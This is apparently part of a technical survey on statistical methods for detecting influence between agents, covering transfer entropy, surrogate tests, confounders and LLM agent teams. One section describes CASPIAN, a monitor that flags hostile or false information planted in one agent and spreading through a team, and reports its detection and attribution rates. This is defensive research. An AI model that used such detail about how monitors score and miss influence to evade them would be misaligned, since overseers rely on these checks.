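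Masking may also be incomplete in some models. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compares blocking attention to a peer's message with deleting the message. It lists only 8 of the 32 layers in its Qwen model as accepting a mask, compared with all layers in its Llama and Gemma models.

Goodall and colleagues applied the measure to three collections of dialogues, using the small open model Llama 3.2-3B to score them:

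| Dialogues | Direction of influence | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 generated arguments | Flexible speaker to rigid speaker | 0.51 |
| | Rigid speaker to flexible speaker | 0.45 |
| 300 requests for a donation | Persuader to persuadee | 1.70 |
| | Persuadee to persuader | 0.05 |
| 133 therapy sessions | Therapist to client, low-quality sessions | 1.62 |
| | Therapist to client, high-quality sessions | 0.76 |

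The generated arguments are the only AI dialogues in the table, and they did not come from interacting agents. GPT-5-nano wrote both sides of each 20-turn dialogue in response to a single request, from a prompt that described both speakers as flexible or rigid. The difference of 0.06 bits shows that the measure responds to the style of a dialogue, which is all that Goodall and colleagues claim.

The donation dialogues give a much larger difference. The persuader had the stronger influence in 98% of them, and the same asymmetry appeared with two other scoring models. However, in a supplementary regression that adjusts for message length and predictability, the value for messages with the persuadee as target is 2.24 bits per token *lower* than for those with the persuader as target, which suggests the opposite direction. A reversed label seems the most likely explanation, since the averages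 from all three models agree, but the discrepancy matters because the measure is supposed to establish the direction of influence.

Influence on the persuadee's words did not predict whether the persuadee gave money (p = 0.84). Telling a personal story was associated with lower transfer entropy, perhaps because a story about the persuader's own life helps little in predicting the persuadee's next sentence. An analyst who wants to know which agent changed another's decision should therefore record the decision as well as the text.

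The higher figure for low-quality therapy sessions fits the expectation that a good therapist in this style follows the client's lead. However, only 23 sessions were of low quality, and with one of the other scoring models the difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.055).

These values are not readily comparable across scoring models or collections. On the same donation dialogues, Mistral-7B gave 2.61 bits per token and Llama gave 1.70. The window also differed, with 16 past turns for the donation dialogues and five for the other two collections. Goodall and colleagues recommend using the same scoring model throughout a study. They also note that a causal reading requires a stationary conversation and no hidden influence on both speakers, but real conversations often change topic.

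### CASPIAN's score for each pair, channel and turn

Semantic transfer entropy requires a language model to process every target message twice. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation. It runs while the agents are working and adds less than 1% to the time per turn. The method looks for *cascades*, in which false or hostile information enters through one agent and spreads through the team, and then tries to identify the agents that spread it.

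CASPIAN converts a log into directed events on four channels: messages, shared memory, tools, and execution data such as response time, token use and errors. It expands each broadcast into one event per agent that can observe it. For text, each event becomes a compact vector based on an embedding. If a source reaches the same target several times through one channel in a turn, CASPIAN averages the vectors. The score for source i, target j and channel c in turn t is a conditional mutual information:

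score = I( uᵢ(t) ; vⱼ(t) | hⱼ(t−1) )

Here u is the source's signal, v is the target's signal and h is a moving average of the target's past states in that channel, with less weight on older turns. CASPIAN updates h only after computing the score, so the h used in the score excludes the target's present state.

The source and target signals come from the same turn, so the direction of a score depends on the log's record of who sent what to whom rather than on the source's signal coming earlier, as in Schreiber's transfer entropy. The context trap may also apply here. Venkatesh and colleagues build the target's state from events that *affect* the target. If those vectors encode the messages it received, the target's history contains the source's earlier messages, and conditioning on that history will remove part of a steady influence from the score. The present source and target signals could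 also match just because both describe the same message.

### An information estimate from a few turns

Mutual information is a property of a probability distribution, so one turn is not enough to estimate it. CASPIAN's score for a turn is a running estimate from all the turns so far, with older turns given gradually less weight.

The estimate needs few observations because it assumes a simple form of dependence called a *Gaussian copula*. According to DRIADA's *INTENSE*, the documentation of a neuroscience tool that uses the same idea, the analyst replaces each value with its rank, maps the ranks onto a bell curve, and calculates the information from the correlations. For two single series with correlation r, the result is −½ log₂(1 − r²), so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 0.21 bits. CASPIAN does the same with vectors, after removing the part of the dependence that the target's history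 accounts for. The estimate can miss influences that correlations do not show, such as when a target responds to whether the source's last two moves matched.

Even correlations are hard to estimate from a short log. If the source, target and history vectors have four numbers each, there are 78 variances and covariances to estimate. With 20 equally weighted turns from unrelated agents, the uncorrected estimate of influence would average about 1 bit instead of zero. CASPIAN uses *shrinkage*, which pulls unstable estimates towards a simpler pattern. This should reduce the false influence, but it can also lower the estimate of real influence.

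Venkatesh and colleagues describe no surrogates or other null for the individual scores, so there is no way to tell how large a score would be without any influence. They also set negative scores to zero. They present the method's lack of need for harmless calibration runs as an advantage. The missing null may be acceptable for detecting cascades, because the alarm depends largely on how the whole pattern of scores changes from turn to turn, and a constant bias would mostly cancel out. But the bias would remain when an analyst tests whether one particular agent influences another at all.

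### What a moving average leaves out

A moving average reduces the target's whole past to one vector and loses the order of events. For example, if an agent alternates between writing code and reviewing it, its state may resemble the one two turns earlier more than the last one. If each state is 0.9 times the state two turns before, plus noise, the last two states explain 81% of the variance of the next. A moving average that gives half its weight to the latest state, a quarter to the one before and so on explains only 16%, because it blends writing with reviewing.

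If a source repeats the target's state from two turns earlier and has no effect on the target, the conditional mutual information is zero when the history is the target's last two states. When the history is the moving average, adding the source lowers the unexplained share of the variance from 0.84 to 0.19, which gives ½ log₂(0.84/0.19), or 1.07 bits, of false influence per turn.

The history also covers only one channel. When CASPIAN scores a message, it doesn't condition on what the target had just read from memory or received from a tool. If the target looks up a figure and then mentions it, CASPIAN may attribute the mention to a source that mentioned the same figure. The history likewise omits messages from other agents, unless they are part of the target's recorded state.

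### How well CASPIAN finds cascades and their origins

Venkatesh and colleagues tested the method on 727 scenarios, 169 harmless and 558 with an attack. They ran each scenario in four frameworks for building agent teams (AutoGen, CrewAI, MetaGPT and LLM Debate), which produced 2,908 logs.

On AutoGen, the AUROC was 0.942, meaning that a randomly chosen attacked run scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless run 94% of the time. With false alarms limited to 5% of harmless runs, CASPIAN detected 86.8% of the attacks and a language model that read the complete log detected 71.3%. But AutoGen had only 169 harmless runs, so CASPIAN's detection threshold depends on the eight or so that scored highest. The results for LLM Debate are less certain because the AUROC is 0.915 in one table and 0.875 in another for what appears to be the same setting.

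Accounting for the target's history and using channels other than messages both improved detection. Across all frameworks, the AUROC fell from 0.906 to 0.797 without conditioning on that history, and to 0.806 with messages as the only channel. A fuller estimate of conditional transfer entropy raised the AUROC only to 0.908, and it detected fewer attacks at the 5% false-alarm rate (75.2% against 79.0%). Compressing the history therefore seems to do little harm to detection, which only requires the score to separate attacked runs from harmless ones.

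Naming the responsible agents depends more directly on the individual scores. CASPIAN takes the *origin* to be the agent with the most outgoing influence when the cascade begins. In three of the frameworks, it named the right agent in 72.8% to 86.0% of successful cascades, compared with 20% for a random guess in a team of five. The true origin was known independently of the scores because it was the agent that first received the planted material.

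The *bridge* is the agent that carries the corrupted information into another role, group or channel. CASPIAN looks for an agent with high incoming and outgoing influence, and found the right one in 65.0% to 73.4% of cascades. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to well-connected agents, which normally receive and send so much that their scores resemble those of a bridge. CASPIAN correctly identified the origin, the bridge and the *amplifier* (the agent whose corrupted output is reused by the most other agents) together in only 33% to 51% of cascades.

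## Deciding whether a measured influence exceeds chance

The estimated transfer entropy between two agents is almost never exactly zero, even if they have never interacted, because one agent's past fits some of the noise in a finite record of the other. The analyst therefore needs to know how large an estimate chance alone would produce.

For agents with two moves and one step of history, Barnett and Bossomaier's chi-square distribution gives a simple formula. In a long record of n rounds, unconnected agents produce an estimate of T bits or more with a probability of about 2^(−nT). They would produce an estimate of at least 0.02 bits in a quarter of 100-round records, but in only about one in a million 1,000-round records. The formula assumes that both series are stationary and that the calculation includes enough of the target's history. Many other estimators have no such formula, so analysts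 use surrogates.

### How a surrogate test works

The analyst first measures the transfer entropy from the real source to the target, then replaces the source with a surrogate and measures again. After many surrogates, the p-value is:

p = (surrogates that score at least as high as the real source + 1) / (number of surrogates + 1)

If the real source scores higher than all 19 surrogates, p is 1/20, or 0.05. The real source counts as one of the 20 because, without any influence, it is no more likely than the others to score highest. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) points out that many software packages leave the real source out of the count, which here would give a p-value of zero and pass any threshold.

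The test requires surrogates that resemble the real source in everything except its link to the target. *JIDT* (2014), which describes a software toolkit for transfer entropy, adds that the surrogates must preserve the relation between the target's next value and its past values. The usual approach is therefore to alter only the source. If the test uses the source's last two moves, shuffling single moves would also break up those two-move histories, so *JIDT* recommends shuffling each history as a unit.

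### What each kind of surrogate preserves

| Surrogate | How the analyst makes it | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Shuffle all the source's values | How often each value occurs | The order of the values, including any drift |
| Circular shift | Move the series along in time and wrap its end round to the start | Almost all of the order within the source | The alignment between the source and the target |
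| Phase randomization | Split the series into sine waves, shift each one at random and add them up again | The average, and the linear correlation between values at different times | Nonlinear patterns and the timing of any drift |
| Within-block permutation | Divide the run into blocks of time and shuffle inside each block | How often each value occurs in each block, and so any slow drift | The order inside each block |

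Plain permutation is the most common choice for discrete data, but it assumes that every ordering of the values is equally likely. Most series are *autocorrelated*, meaning that each value resembles the ones just before it. In their 2022 review, Yuan and Shou simulated pairs of unconnected island populations and tested whether their correlation exceeded chance. Permutation flagged 30% to 92% of the pairs, when it should have flagged 5%. A slowly changing population stays high or low for long periods, so two of them can easily seem related over one record. Shuffling removes those periods, so the surrogates correlate only weakly.

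Phase randomization preserves each series' autocorrelation. It wrongly flagged 4% of pairs when the populations fluctuated around an equilibrium and 21% when they followed random walks, which are not stationary.

Those were tests of correlation. Transfer entropy should be less affected because it conditions on the target's own history, but it can still be affected. *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) notes that permutation tests of Granger causality have produced the same excess of false positives as the F-test and the chi-square test.

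A circular shift preserves autocorrelation, but it places the last value next to the first, which can create a jump that the real series never makes. In *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, Yuan and Shou (2024) avoid this by cutting r values off each end of one series and sliding the other along it. They prove that the test keeps false positives at or below the chosen level if the series that slides is stationary. At the 5% level, the smallest usable r is 19, and the measured influence must then be higher at the real alignment than at all 38 shifted ones. An ordinary surrogate test needs only 19 comparisons, but this test needs more because neighbouring shifts are nearly copies of each other and so provide less evidence.

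Yuan and Shou also warn that most surrogates test whether two series are related at all, not whether the source helps predict the target beyond what the target's own history does. In *Estimating Transfer Entropy in Continuous Time Between Neural Spike Trains*, time shifts removed the ordinary correlation between source and target along with any influence. The surrogates' estimated transfer entropy was therefore well below that of an unshifted pair with no influence, so comparing the two would have produced many false positives.

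*Local permutation* solved this problem by exchanging source histories only between moments when the target's history was similar. If the agents can only cooperate or defect, the analyst can shuffle the source's previous moves separately within the rounds after the target cooperated and the rounds after it defected.

An analyst who can run the agents many times can also make surrogates by shuffling the runs, as *Efficient Transfer Entropy Analysis of Non-Stationary Neural Time Series* does with repetitions. This pairs the source series from one run with the target series from another. Anything that happens at the same stage of every run, such as a learning schedule or the planning phase of a task, remains in both series. The method seems well suited to language-model teams, whose logs are often too short to divide into blocks.

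### Learners that never met

Papadopoulos and Psannis measured how often these methods give the wrong answer when the right one is known. A learner explores by choosing its move at random. The probability that it explores starts at 100%, falls by 0.05% of its current value each round, and levels off at 2% after 7,823 of the 12,000 rounds. The rounds before that are the *training transient*.

Each of the two games had 100 replications with different random seeds. Each replication had six separate runs and supplied 20 directed pairs, each matching a learner from one run with a learner from another, for a total of 2,000 pairs per game. The paired learners could not have influenced each other, so a sound test at the 5% level, with 200 surrogates per pair, would flag about 100 of the 2,000.

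| Method | False positives, social dilemma | False positives, coordination race |
|---|---|---|
| Plain permutation, whole run | 100.00% | 99.95% |
| Circular shift, whole run | 100% | 98.2% |
| Plain permutation, transient excluded | 3.05% | 11.8% |
| Permutation within blocks of training time, whole run | 5.25% | 5.50% |
| Conditioning on training time, whole run | 5.05% | 8.55% |

Excluding the transient means analysing only the last 4,000 rounds. Within-block permutation uses the whole run, divided into 32 blocks of 375 rounds. Conditioning on training time uses the same blocks and surrogates but adds the block number to the target's history, so that it tests whether the source helps to predict the target within a block.

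By the end of training, these learners cooperated in only about 1% of rounds, which leaves little for any test to flag. Random series with the same frequencies gave 2.65%, so the low figure of 3.05% doesn't mean that exclusion is an unusually conservative method.

In the coordination race, many learners were still changing after the transient. In the social dilemma, 95.7% of the late series passed KPSS, a standard stationarity test, but only 56.8% did in the race. Waiting longer did not lower the race's false-positive rate, which was 8.1% for the middle 4,000 rounds and 11.8% for the last 4,000.

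### Why drift links unconnected agents

Both learners explore less as training goes on, so each one's moves contain information about training progress that helps predict the other's moves.

Suppose X and Y play in separate runs and have no contact. Each cooperates at random half the time for the first 500 rounds, then 10% of the time for the next 500. If X has just cooperated, there is an 83% chance that the round is in the first half, when Y also cooperates more often. Y's own last move helps indicate which half the round is in, but X's move adds information. With one step of history, the transfer entropy from X to Y is 0.02 bits. The chi-square formula gives a one-in-a-million chance of an estimate this large from 1,000 rounds, but it is the expected result for these two agents.

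Plain permutation spreads X's cooperation evenly over the run, so the shuffled moves no longer indicate the stage of training. The surrogates score close to zero, and the real series scores clearly higher. A circular shift usually lines up X's early rounds with some of Y's later ones, which weakens the connection in a similar way. If the analyst instead shuffles X's moves separately within each half, the surrogates still contain more cooperation in the first half. They then score about 0.02 bits, as the real series does, so the real score no longer appears to exceed chance.

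Papadopoulos and Psannis confirmed that drift alone is enough to trigger the test by replacing the learners with simulated coin tosses. The test flagged all 2,000 pairs when the probability of heads fell over time, but 5.80% when it stayed constant with the same overall share of heads.

Several obvious precautions did not work. Giving each learner its own exploration schedule left the false-positive rate at 100%, because each learner's moves still revealed the stage of training. Conditioning on the moves of a third, unconnected learner also left it at 100%. Ignoring small estimates would have discarded genuine links, some of which were weaker than the false links' median of 0.012 bits. A cutoff high enough to remove every false link would have removed 21.7% of the genuine ones.

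Keeping the exploration rate constant reduced the false-positive rate only to 23.5%, probably because learning itself changes how the agents play. With neural-network learners, the false-positive rate was 44.0%. Using the change from one move to the next lowered the rate to 5.0%, but the test then measures influence between changes in moves rather than between the moves themselves.

Language-model agents have no exploration schedule, but their conversations often have stages. If two agents in separate conversations both begin by asking questions and end by agreeing, pooling all their turns could likewise make one appear to influence the other.

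### What the remedies miss

A test that never flags anything has no false positives, so Papadopoulos and Psannis also inserted real links into the unconnected pairs. In each round, the target copied the source's previous move with a fixed probability and otherwise kept its own move. When that probability was 4%, within-block permutation detected 82.5% of the links in the social dilemma, and conditioning on training time detected 58.0% of the same links. In the coordination race, the two methods detected 89.0% and 61.0%, respectively.

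Excluding the transient detected influence in 48.5% of cases in the social dilemma, but this comparison is less even because the last 4,000 rounds are only a third of the data and the source's moves vary less in them. Plain permutation over the whole run flagged every pair at every copying probability, including zero, so its positive results are uninformative.

None of the remedies was reliable when Papadopoulos and Psannis put four learners in each run of the social dilemma instead of one. The false positive rate was 8.20% with the transient excluded, 9.80% with within-block permutation and 20.25% with conditioning on training time. Only 43.7% of these series passed the stationarity test after the transient. The learners may still have been adapting to one another, but the experiment did not establish the cause. It suggests that the number of learners in a run matters more than the game,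 because when both games have four learners, most of the difference between their earlier exclusion results disappears.

Within-block permutation also requires behaviour to stay nearly constant within each block. When the simulated coins' probabilities changed appreciably within a block, the false-positive rate rose from 6.50% to 31.75%.

When influence is slow, a test can make the opposite error and miss it. In another experiment, three agents ignored everything they observed and cooperated less and less over the run. Two learners in the same match could respond to them through a public signal, so influence could run from the three agents to the learners but not back. Excluding the transient detected this influence in 57.50% of pairs, compared with 43.17% for within-block permutation. The permuted surrogates keep the source's slow decline, so the permutation test treats any influence carried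 by that decline as chance. Exclusion is therefore the better choice when an analyst expects one agent to wear down another's objections gradually, provided enough of the record remains.

### Testing many pairs

A team of 10 agents has 10 × 9 = 90 directed pairs. If no agent influences any other, testing each pair at the 5% level will produce 4.5 false links on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false link is 99%. Testing three lags for each pair raises the number of tests to 270 and the expected number of false links to 13.5.

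The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 90 tests, each p-value must be at most 0.05/90, or about 0.00056. This limits the chance of reporting any false link to 5%, even if the tests are related, as they will be when agents broadcast to the whole group. Meeting this threshold requires at least 1,799 surrogates for each pair, because the smallest p-value that N surrogates can give is 1/(N + 1). With 200 surrogates, the smallest is 1/201, or about 0.005, so no link could pass.

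If a target has nine possible sources and none of them influences it, the strongest of the nine estimates will still pass an ordinary 5% test about 37% of the time, assuming the estimates are independent. *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing* (Novelli, Wollstadt and colleagues, 2019) uses a *maximum statistic* to correct for this.

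A fair test compares the highest score among the nine real sources with the highest among nine surrogates. The analyst replaces all nine sources with surrogates, records the highest score, and repeats this many times to see how often that score reaches the real maximum. With 10 targets, each test can use a significance level of 0.005 (0.05/10), and 199 surrogates per source are enough for that. In simulated networks of up to 100 parts, the full method of Novelli and colleagues averaged over 98% for both the share of reported links that were real and the share of real links that it found. It had 10,000 observations of each part, far more than most agent logs contain.

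A looser correction for multiple testing, such as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, may be enough if the analyst only wants a shortlist of links to check by intervention. This procedure limits the expected share of false links among those reported, rather than the chance of reporting any false link.

Correcting for multiple tests cannot compensate for unsuitable surrogates. In the example of X and Y, the one-in-a-million result would easily remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 90 tests.

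When each run is short, an analyst can combine evidence from several. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used a related information measure to test each group of agents separately on the number-guessing task, then combined the p-values with Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms. Five independent runs with a p-value of 0.15 each give a combined p-value of about 0.04. However, errors also add up, so if the surrogates score slightly too low in every run, the combined result can become significant without any influence.

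### A procedure for the analyst

A careful analyst would:

1. **Fix the tests in advance.** Choose the series, histories and lags before looking at the results, or choose them on separate runs. If the lag is uncertain, test a range and count every lag as a test. Set aside any agent that always makes the same move. Shuffling a constant series changes nothing, so its p-value is always 1, which says nothing about whether the agent has influence.

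2. **Look for drift.** Plot how often each move or label occurs over the run, and apply a stationarity test. The result indicates how much drift the surrogates have to preserve. Passing it does not guarantee a sound test.

3. **Choose surrogates that preserve the drift.** With many similar runs, swap sources between runs. With one long run, permute within blocks and try several block lengths. In the social dilemma, Papadopoulos and Psannis found acceptable false-positive rates with anything from 16 to 256 blocks, but 16.5% with eight and 78% with four. If the expected influence is slow, exclude the transient instead.

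4. **Try the test where the answer is known.** Pair agents from different runs and count how many pairs the test flags. If the share is clearly above 5%, the surrogates are unsuitable for the real pairs as well. Then insert copied moves at several rates to find the weakest link that the test can detect.

5. **Test both directions and correct for the number of tests.** Use enough surrogates for the corrected threshold to be reachable. A significant result from A to B and a non-significant one from B to A do not establish that A has more influence, because the two estimates may be almost equal. To claim that A leads, check whether the difference between them is consistent across runs.

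6. **Report the size of the estimate as well as the p-value.** Subtract the surrogates' average score from the estimate, which removes most of the bias from a short record. If a result is not significant, state the weakest link that the test could have detected. If the series were still drifting, treat the result as inconclusive.

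## Ruling out shared inputs, third agents and anticipation

An estimate can be far above chance even when the source has no influence on the target. Suppose that each round, the result of a fair public coin toss reaches agent A at once and agent B one round later, and each agent plays the toss it has just received. B's next move then always equals A's last move. The tosses are independent, so B's own history doesn't help predict its next move, and the transfer entropy from A to B is 1 bit. Yet replacing A's moves with random ones would not change how B plays.

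Surrogates don't expose this problem, because A's moves really do predict B's. The remedy is to include the suspected common driver, C, in both predictions:

T(A→B | C) = H(B′ | B, C) − H(B′ | B, A, C)

Here B′ is B's next move, and the other letters stand for recorded pasts. The last toss already determines B's next move, so both terms are zero, and so is this *conditional transfer entropy*. In a linear Granger test, the analyst adds the driver's past values to both the restricted and the full model.

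The remedy works only if the driver is recorded accurately. If 10% of the recorded tosses are wrong, the record leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about B's next move. Knowing A's last move removes all of that uncertainty, so the conditional test still gives 0.47 bits of influence. This problem is likely when an analyst conditions on a daily price but the agents read a live one.

A shared signal can even look like feedback. Suppose two agents watch a market that is either up or down and stays the same from one round to the next 90% of the time. Each agent independently reads the market correctly 80% of the time and reports its reading. Two readings identify the state of the market better than one, so each agent's report helps to predict the other's next report. With one step of history, the transfer entropy is 0.03 bits in each direction. By the chi-square formula, chance alone would produce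 an estimate that large in about one in a billion 1,000-round records.

### When conditioning reveals or creates a link

The pairwise test can also miss a real influence. Suppose a random public bit appears each round, and B then plays 0 if A's last move matched the bit and 1 if it didn't (an *exclusive or*). Flipping A's move would flip B's every time. But whatever A played, B is equally likely to play 0 or 1, so the pairwise transfer entropy is zero. Once the bit is known, A's move determines B's, and the conditional transfer entropy is 1 bit.

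*Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) uses examples of this kind to argue that conditioning on a third series removes *redundant* information, which either series could supply alone, but adds *synergy*, which the two supply only in combination, so it doesn't simply subtract the third series' contribution. In the example, the public bit also has a conditional score of 1 bit. The two scores add up to 2 bits about a move that has only 1 bit of uncertainty, so an analyst can't use them to divide the influence between the two sources. James and colleagues would count only the information unique to one source as flowing from it, although they concede that there is no generally accepted way to measure this. For an engineer, the synergy should probably count, because changing A's move changes B's.

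Conditioning can create a false link too. Suppose a moderator draws a card marked 0 or 1 each round, shows it privately to B, and publicly posts only whether A's move matched the card. B plays that number in the next round. A has no effect on B, and the pairwise transfer entropy is correctly zero. But anyone who knows A's move and the post can work out the card, so conditioning on the post raises the transfer entropy to 1 bit.

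The numbers in this log follow exactly the same distribution as in the exclusive-or game, so no test on them can distinguish the two cases. The analyst has to know that A's move caused the moderator's post but not the random bit. The safest inputs to condition on are therefore those that the source could not have affected.

### What AI agents have in common

Agents often share a base model and a system prompt. If these stay fixed during a run, conditioning on them makes no difference, because they contain no information about what changes from one round to the next. But they make agents respond alike to whatever changes. Two copies of a model that read the same search results, for example, tend to write similar things. A prompt can also become a common driver when the analyst pools runs with different prompts. If half the runs had a prompt that encouraged cooperation, one agent's cooperation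 will predict the other's only because it indicates which prompt they had.

Shared memory is harder to classify because its role depends on who wrote each entry. An entry that a user wrote is a common driver, while an entry that A wrote is a channel through which A influences B. Conditioning on everything in the memory would remove A's influence through it along with the effect of the common driver, so a useful log records who wrote each entry.

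When the shared input isn't recorded, the analyst can compare connected agents with unconnected ones. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) measures how far an agent's neighbours move in the direction of its latest belief change during the next round. It then subtracts the movement expected from the same number of agents in 20 randomly rewired networks. If all the agents are drifting towards the same answer, the subtraction removes most of that drift. It works less well if neighbours share more inputs than unconnected agents do, as neighbours who specialise in the same subject probably would.

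### Ten agents linked only by feedback

In Riedl's number-guessing task, ten agents exchange no messages and learn only whether the sum of their guesses was above or below a hidden target. Each guess is an integer from 0 to 50, and the agents don't know how large the group is. If they all respond the same way, they lower their guesses together, overshoot, and raise them together. A baseline group of identical binary searchers, which always guess the midpoint of the remaining range, solved the task only when the target was divisible by the group size.

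A pairwise test might well find influence in such a group, and that finding would be partly right because the feedback, unlike the public coin, depends on what the agents do. If an engineer changed one guess enough to turn "too high" into "too low", all ten agents could respond. Conditioning on the full feedback history would remove this influence, along with any similarity that comes from reading the same signal. The agents have no other channel, so the result should then be zero. A clearly positive value would indicate a leak between agents or a fault in the test.

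Riedl tested instead for synergy, which is information about two agents' next guesses that neither agent's current guess provides alone. The main experiment ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first prompt gave plain instructions, the second added a persona for each agent, and the third added the persona and a request to consider what the other agents might guess. Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts.

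The main surrogates were made by shuffling short blocks of rounds for all the agents together. This destroys the agents' responses to feedback as well as any coordination, so a result stronger than the surrogates' does not rule out a common driver. A better control is to subtract the behaviour of the binary searchers, which follow the feedback without coordinating.

Against the shuffled data, 37% of the plain groups, 44% of the persona groups and 18% of the groups told to consider others showed significant synergy. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two, the result depended on the control. With linear time trends removed, the plain and persona groups showed synergy and the groups told to consider others did not (p = 0.991). With the binary searchers' behaviour subtracted, which Riedl regards as the stricter control, only the groups told to consider others showed it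 (p = 0.025). This reversal suggests that much of the synergy in the plain and persona groups came from following the same feedback. But a single p-value of 0.025 among so many analyses is weak evidence that the groups told to consider others coordinated.

The study also tested whether the group's error predicted its own next value better than the individual guesses did. Only about 3.5% of groups passed at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance, yet Fisher's method gave a combined p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. This might reflect a small real effect in most groups, or surrogates that score slightly too low in all of them.

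In the groups told to consider others, the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error, but no better than the guesses of the best pair among them. Riedl attributes this to the agents adjusting to the group's signal rather than forming links with particular agents.

### Owners and newcomers on Moltbook

On a public platform, the common driver of two agents may be a person who operates both. Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and became famous when its agents appeared to found a religion and declare hostility to humanity. A security breach then revealed that about 17,000 human accounts operated its claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each.

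Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to distinguish agents that acted on their own schedule from those that people prompted. The software wakes each agent at regular intervals of at least four hours, so irregular posting suggests that a person intervened. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were regular enough to look autonomous (a ratio below 0.5) and 54.8% looked human-influenced (above 1).

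These percentages are rough because Li had no agents whose true status was known. The main validation uses a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether human-influenced agents or agents on automatic schedules returned first.

The evidence of common control is stronger for four accounts that wrote 32% of the comments Li first collected. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. In a pairwise test, one account could easily appear to drive another, but a script that posted from each account in turn is a more likely explanation.

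Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, controlled for shared topics without having to record them. When an agent commented on someone else's post, they checked whether the agent's later posts were more similar to that post than its earlier ones were. They repeated the comparison with random same-day posts that the agent had not commented on. A news event that changed what everyone wrote about would affect both comparisons. The average change was close to zero and similar to the random baseline, so commenting on a post did not seem to affect what an agent posted later. This analysis would not detect influence within a comment thread.

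Communities can also become more uniform without any agent influencing another. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 Moltbook forums over 18 weeks and found that posts became significantly more similar in 12 of them. But agents active for at least ten weeks did not converge significantly in any of those 12. Newcomers' first posts were already more similar to their chosen forum (0.47) than to a random other forum (0.34), and agents whose posts fitted in stayed slightly longer (3.69 weeks against 3.40). An analyst should therefore follow the same agents throughout a study, because arrivals and departures can change a group's average even when no member changes.

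The owners' prompts are missing from all of these data. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, conclude that public traces alone cannot show how far Moltbook agents act on their own decisions. No conditional test can correct for an unrecorded driver. Kayaalp and Sayed (2023), in *Causal Influences over Social Learning Networks*, avoid this problem by defining influence as the change that would follow if someone set one agent's belief from outside. They calculate it from a model in which agents combine their neighbours' beliefs over a known network. The result depends on whether the agents update that way, which is far from certain for language models.

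### Influence that passes through a third agent

A third agent can also pass on a real influence from one agent to another. Suppose A tosses a fair coin each round, M repeats A's last move 90% of the time, and B repeats M's last move 90% of the time. B then matches the move A made two rounds earlier 82% of the time. With two steps of A's history, the transfer entropy from A to B is 0.32 bits. Conditioning on M's last move reduces it to zero.

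That zero means only that A does not influence B directly. Changing A's moves would still change B's through M. An engineer should condition on M to learn whose messages B reads, but not to find the origin of an error, because the error reached B through M.

*Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings* (Sun and Bollt, 2015) defines causation entropy as transfer entropy conditioned on any chosen set of series. Sun and Bollt simulated a chain of chaotic units in which Z influenced Y and Y influenced X. The transfer entropy from Z to X was positive, but the causation entropy from Z to X, conditioned on X and Y, was close to zero.

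In another of their networks, Z did not influence X even indirectly, yet the transfer entropy from Z to X was positive. X's next state depended almost entirely on its neighbour Y, and Y's state depended on X's state one step earlier. Z had also received that earlier state, so it contained part of X's past that the one-step history left out. Conditioning on Y removed this false link, and a longer history for X would probably have removed much of it too.

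Sun and Bollt choose which series to condition on by adding them one at a time. The analyst starts with the series, possibly the target's own, that carries the most information about the target's next value. The analyst then keeps adding whichever series contributes the most information beyond those already chosen, and stops when none contributes more than a small threshold. This procedure fails in the exclusive-or game because neither A's move nor the public bit is informative alone, so the search stops before adding either.

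Exact copying can also hide influence. If M repeats A perfectly and B repeats M perfectly, A's earlier move and M's later one contain the same information, so a test that conditions each on the other will show no influence on B from either. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* recommends first using interventions, where possible, to find which agents affect the target, and only then using transfer entropy to measure how much information each one transfers.

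Conditioning on many agents also requires a great deal of data. For agents with two moves and one step of history, each additional agent doubles the number of cells in the table of counts. The last column below gives the average plug-in estimate when every agent is tossing its own fair coin:

| Other agents conditioned on | Cells | Average estimate in 1,000 rounds without influence |
|---|---|---|
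| 0 | 8 | 0.001 bits |
| 1 | 16 | 0.003 bits |
| 3 | 64 | 0.01 bits |
| 8 | 2,048 | 0.2 bits |

The last row shows a team of ten, with each pair conditioned on all the other agents. At that size, the transfer entropy table has more cells than the record has rounds. A linear Granger test needs less data because each agent adds only one weight per step to each model, but it would miss the exclusive-or relationship. Conditioning on the shared signal itself often takes less data than conditioning on all the agents that respond to it. Routing rules can further reduce the number of agents to condition on.

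### An agent that predicts its partner

An agent can also seem to drive its partner because it predicts the partner well. Suppose B repeats its own move from three rounds earlier 90% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. A watches B and, each round, plays the move it expects B to make next. B never sees A's moves.

A's last move is therefore a copy of the move B made three rounds before the one the analyst is trying to predict. B's most recent move says nothing about its next one, so an analyst who uses one step of history starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. A's last move reduces this to 0.47 bits, and A appears to drive B. The results change completely as the histories get longer:

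| Steps of history for each agent | Transfer entropy from A to B | Transfer entropy from B to A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| 3 | 0 bits | 0.47 bits |

With one step of history, the test gets the direction backwards. It misses B's influence because A's current move depends on B's move two rounds earlier, which a one-step history leaves out. With two steps, the agents seem to influence each other. A's false influence on B disappears only with three steps, because B's own history then includes the move that A was copying.

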